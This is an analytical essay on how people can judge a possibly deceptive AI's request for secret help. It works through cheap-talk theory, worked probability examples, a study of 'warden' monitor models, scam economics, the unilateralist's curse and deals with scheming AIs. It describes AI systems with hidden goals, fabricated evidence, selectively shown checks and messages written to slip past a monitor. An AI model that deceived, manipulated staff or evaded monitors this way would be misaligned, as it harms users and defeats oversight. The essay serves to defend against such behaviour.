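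Suppose an AI monitor can measure exactly how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Its users want their response to match the threat, but the monitor aims for a response 0.1 higher. If users believed its exact figures, it would exaggerate, and if they subtracted 0.1, it would exaggerate more. It can still tell them truthfully whether the threat is above or below 0.3. Users who hear "low" respond at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and users who hear "high" respond at 0.65. When the threat is exactly 0.3, the monitor's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. For threats below 0.3, the low response is closer to its target, and for threats above 0.3, the high response is closer, so it gains nothing by lying. If it aimed for a response 0.25 higher or more, users couldn't rely on even this rough report. If one side's gain is always the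 other's loss, cheap talk is no better than noise, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

The monitor's users know how strongly it is biased toward exaggeration, but Jenny doesn't know Atlas's aims. Atlas can't settle the question by telling her, because she can't verify what it says about its aims either.

Jenny could ignore all AI warnings. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is always consistent with rationality in a narrow sense, because a speaker whom nobody listens to might as well babble. But they think ignoring a speaker is absurd when people share a language and some interests. They recommend starting with the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" Atlas's warning might be meant to protect the public or to stop a rival model, and Jenny needs evidence other than its messages to find out which.

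Some offers are riskier for a liar than for an honest speaker. If Atlas had invited Jenny to show the results to anyone she liked before acting, a careful reader could have exposed any falsehood in them. A deceptive AI could still make this offer if it thought she wouldn't accept, so she would learn little from the offer unless she actually showed the results to someone.

### How much can a check change the odds?

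As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of AI systems are deceptive, and that the deceptive ones ask someone for secret help in 5% of their conversations. Honest systems do so in 0.1% of theirs, always because of a real danger. An independent check passes 80% of true warnings and 10% of false ones.

| In 100,000 conversations | Deceptive AI | Honest AI | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
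| All conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| The AI asks for secret help | 100 | 98 | 51% |
| The warning then passes the check | 10 | 78 | 11% |
| The warning fails the check instead | 90 | 20 | 82% |

A deceptive system is 50 times as likely as an honest one to ask for secret help, but honest systems are 49 times as common, so the chance of deception after such a request is close to even. Checking the warning can then raise or lower that chance a lot. The check isn't perfect, because records may be incomplete and a clever forgery may go undetected.

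If the AI controls the evidence, false warnings may pass a test as often as true ones. Suppose 80% of each pass. That leaves 80 deceptive requests and about 78 honest ones, so the chance of deception is still 51%. The person has learned nothing about whether the warning is true but may feel much more confident, as Shulgin did after his tour of the Soviet Union.

Nobody knows the real rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 0.2% of systems were deceptive, a request for secret help would raise the chance of deception to about 9%. The example also leaves out honest mistakes and stories a chatbot tells without any aim. With those included, a failed check would still be good evidence against the warning, but weaker evidence that the AI had lied.

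When a warning passes the test, about one request in nine still comes from a deceptive system. That risk may be low enough to justify raising an alarm, but it is far too high to justify handing over a password.

### When the AI has unlimited evidence

A deceptive AI can write a hundred supporting documents, invent witnesses to vouch for them and answer every objection within seconds, without the limits on time and accomplices that a human fraudster faces.

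Even a fairly good check can become useless when the AI has many to choose from. Suppose the AI runs ten independent versions of the check in the example and shows the person only one that passed. A false warning will pass at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and a true warning almost always will. After the person sees the pass, the chance of deception is then about 40%, not 11%. With 30 versions it is about 49%, hardly better than with no check. People can avoid this by choosing the check themselves before they see any results, and by counting the failures.

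A second check helps only if it can fail for different reasons from the first. In the example, passing two independent checks would lower the chance of deception to under 2%. But if both checks use the same altered log, or two copies of one model do the checking, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, leaving the chance at 11%. Independence will matter more as people use AI systems to check other AI systems. Claude helped Demir judge another Claude model's code correctly, so models don't always share the relevant fault, but Demir had also run the code himself.

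Asking the AI about itself is a much worse check. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI, putting each question to each model 20 times. No model ever said it was an AI. Three commercial filters for harmful content also failed to flag any of the romance-scam conversations tested, apparently because friendly, supportive messages look harmless.

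### Why do scammers tell implausible stories?

For years, fraudsters sent emails offering a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria, even after the story had become a joke. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurdity was useful. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply begins a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone who would drop out later, leaving the people most likely to pay.

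In Herley's model, an attempt costs *C*, a success brings a net gain of *G*, and *d* is the share of people who would end up paying. Trying everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). For example, if a correspondence costs $20 in labour and a success nets $2,000, about 1% of people must end up paying. If an AI can do the same for two cents, one person in 100,000 is enough.

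Now that AI can hold conversations with so little human labour, a fraudster no longer needs an absurd story to screen out doubters. They can tell everyone a believable one and keep talking to those who doubt it. Schneier and Raghavan predicted this change in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT came out. Interviews with 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* suggest how much labour AI could replace. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts. More senior people took over to get the money, and the researchers expect humans to keep that job for now. People who rely on absurd stories to recognise fraud will need another method.

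The model fits a contained AI less well. Herley assumes that online fraudsters run almost no risk of getting caught, so a failed attempt wastes only their effort. An AI that approached the wrong engineer could face inspection, retraining or shutdown, so it would have reason to choose its targets carefully and look for people who keep secrets. Employees who report strange requests make each attempt riskier for the AI, even if they can't tell whether the requests are honest.

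Herley also suggests planting false targets to waste fraudsters' time. When real victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a fraudster finds by a factor of 1,000, because looking for them becomes too expensive. A developer could do something similar by letting its models talk to pretend sympathisers who report every request for secret help. This would work only if the models couldn't tell the pretend sympathisers from real employees, and some models are already good at recognising tests.

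### A second AI that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, published in May 2026, Lennart Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether a second AI could protect people during a conversation. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home folder.

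Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private advice. It could not see the first AI's reasoning or block its messages. People without a warden made the choice the AI secretly wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for people with one. The warden helped least with hiring, where its effect was small enough that it could be due to chance.

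The warden also made people too suspicious of honest AIs. In honest conversations, the share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. When an honest AI discussed the strengths and weaknesses of two candidates, for instance, the warden sometimes misclassified this as manipulation.

That harm looks small but could add up, because most conversations are honest. If 2% of 100,000 conversations were deceptive, as in the invented example, a warden with these effects would prevent about 700 manipulated decisions and spoil about 8,400 good ones. If people used the warden only after an AI asked for secret help, it would prevent about 35 and spoil about eight. A warden therefore makes most sense for rare and serious requests. Some of the spoiled decisions might not be bad, though. In the file-sharing task, people who had become wary of an honest AI usually offered it a few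 specific files instead of a whole folder, which seems like a good habit.

That a weaker model could do this is encouraging, since people may one day need to supervise systems more capable than any checker they trust. In simulations with AI models in place of the users, a warden no more capable than the user it protected cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. But the manipulator's task was to persuade the user, not to fool the warden. In the experiment with people, both models also came from Google's Gemini family. A misaligned AI that knew about the warden might write messages that the warden would approve, especially if the two shared blind spots.

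### What can someone do without knowing if the warning is true?

Jenny doesn't have to decide whether Atlas is honest before she acts. Some responses make sense in either case.

| Response | If the warning is true | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to keep it secret and tell someone else | More people can help deal with the danger | Someone may expose the lie |
| Report it through an official route | It reaches people who can stop the release | The developer learns that its AI is misleading staff |
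| Save the evidence where the AI can't change it | Investigators can use it | Investigators can compare it with the original records |
| Ask for a short pause before the release | The harm is less likely to happen | The company loses a little time |
| Secretly give the AI more access | It may stop the danger, though other people might have done so | A deceptive AI has the access and may be impossible to stop |

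Only the last response depends on Atlas being honest, and it is the hardest to reverse. Leaking the evidence is less dangerous than giving Atlas more access, but Jenny can't undo a leak if the evidence turns out to be false. She could first ask the people who ran the evaluation for their original results. Atlas might direct her to an accomplice or an invented official, so she should find the reporting route herself, just as a bank customer should look up the bank's number.

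These responses can go wrong when a warning is true. A report may sit unread over a weekend while the danger grows, or Jenny may confide in the person causing it. A company can reduce the first risk by deciding in advance who will answer urgent reports at night and what that person may pause. Jenny can reduce the second by telling two people who don't work for each other. Even so, a person who follows these rules could occasionally fail to prevent a disaster that someone who helped in secret would have stopped.

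### The danger of acting alone

If Jenny refused to leak the evidence, Atlas could ask someone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a problem even if everyone means well. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the one who takes it.

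If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and people's estimates vary around this with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step is worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%.

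These figures assume that people make independent, honest mistakes. A deceptive AI could raise everyone's estimate at once, and it could start with the person it expected to be easiest to convince.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or leave the decision to the group. If they can't consult one another, each can ask whether a majority of those able to act would approve. The slogan for leaving the decision to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought", so Jenny could keep believing Atlas and argue its case to her colleagues without leaking anything by herself.

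The curse also applies to people who can block something. If any employee who heard a warning could stop a release indefinitely, the company would cancel too many good releases, and an AI that wanted a delay would need to convince only one person. A short pause that only the group can extend avoids most of this problem.

One objection is that some people who acted alone were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions on Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online response, emphasizes their admission.

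Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a weaker argument for secretly helping an AI than it may seem. He had worked on the study himself, so he did not rely on a stranger's account of it, and he gave the documents to people who could examine them. Someone who secretly gives an AI a password has often seen only what the AI selected, and no one else can judge whether giving it was a good idea.

### What if the institution is corrupt?

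Reporting a danger through official channels is little use if the report goes to the people responsible for it. In the simulation, the chief executive had already overruled Atlas, and a junior employee might reasonably expect her complaint to be ignored.

Companies can plan for part of this problem. According to AIWI, an organisation focused on whistleblowing at AI companies, Anthropic's policy lets staff report anonymously to the officer responsible for its safety commitments. Complaints about that officer go to the company's president. OpenAI published its policy earlier, in October 2024. These rules work better against one corrupt official than against a decision that the whole leadership supports.

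If Jenny can't trust the leadership because it is corrupt, she has reason to consult a lawyer, a board member or a regulator rather than keep quiet. A lawyer can advise her in confidence on what the law protects, and she can still decide against a leak. She would risk her job, and the outsiders might be slow or lack the expertise to understand the evidence.

Taking a warning outside the company doesn't make it true, since Atlas wanted Jenny to take it there. A deceptive AI might use journalists to damage a rival developer or delay the model due to replace it. If Atlas supplies the documents, picks the journalist and drafts the message, the journalist is really getting Atlas's account. Lynch told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was hard to say Jenny had acted entirely of her own accord, because much of the information that led her to act came from the AI.

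A story in which the company, the courts, the regulators and the press are all corrupt would leave her with nobody to ask. They could all be corrupt in a dictatorship, and these rules would then offer much less protection. Elsewhere, she should doubt the story, because the AI has dismissed as corrupt everyone who could prove it wrong.

### Would a complaint channel help?

An honest AI might ask an employee for secret help because it has no better way to raise a concern. In *AI Assistants Should Have a Direct Line to Their Developers*, Kulveit (2024) proposes giving assistants a way to contact their developers. He compares today's assistants to a customer service representative who has some training but can't easily ask the manager about an unusual case or complain about a policy. With a direct line, ChatGPT could have sent the alert it falsely promised Allan Brooks, and Brooks could have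 asked for a receipt to confirm it.

A channel would also make secret requests easier to judge. Suppose it led honest systems to ask for secret help in only 0.01% of conversations instead of 0.1%, while deceptive systems asked as often as before. In the invented example, the chance that a system making such a request was deceptive would rise from 51% to about 91%. Developers could get a similar effect by training models never to ask for secrecy, provided the training worked on honest models and didn't just teach deceptive ones to ask more subtly.

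An AI could still send false messages through the channel as easily as true ones. A deceptive AI could use it to accuse an honest researcher, or bury a real warning under thousands of trivial ones, so someone would need time to investigate. Users might also object. One reader told Kulveit that the idea was excellent in theory but not in practice, because people would lose privacy if an assistant could pass on what they said. Developers could limit the channel to serious cases and tell users what it sends. If the complaint is about the developer, the AI needs a recipient outside the company for the same reason Jenny does.

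### Making offers to a misaligned AI

A complaint channel is of little use to an AI whose aims conflict with its developer's. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers paying such an AI to be honest. Schemers here are systems that strategically work against the people in charge of them. The proposal is for schemers that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over and that might expect their developer to replace them soon anyway.

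The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or point out security flaws, and in return the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees looked after the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, and would refuse to spend any money on something harmful. In cheap-talk terms, the payment brings the two sides' interests closer together, so an AI that would otherwise lie has a reason to tell the truth.

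The main difficulty is getting the AI to believe the offer. It can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may forget the negotiation while the company keeps a record of everything the AI admitted. Having a separate foundation pay would help, because the AI would not have to rely on the developer. An AI that wanted control of the whole future and thought it could get it would probably refuse any offer people were willing to make.

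Payment could also attract false confessions. Redwood Research expects that some models that haven't schemed will accept a deal for no particular reason. ChatGPT gave Eugene Torres a dubious confession even without an offer of payment. A developer should therefore pay for something it can verify, such as a security flaw that its engineers can reproduce, rather than for a confession alone.

If a misaligned AI had a believable offer and still asked an employee for secret help, the request would look more suspicious than it does today. But an AI that had good reason to distrust its developer might make the same request honestly. Tests with pretend sympathisers could add to that distrust, because a model that learned about them might mistake a real offer for another trick. Redwood Research recommends building a record of kept promises now, including deals that reward an AI at once when it can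 immediately show that its behaviour has improved.
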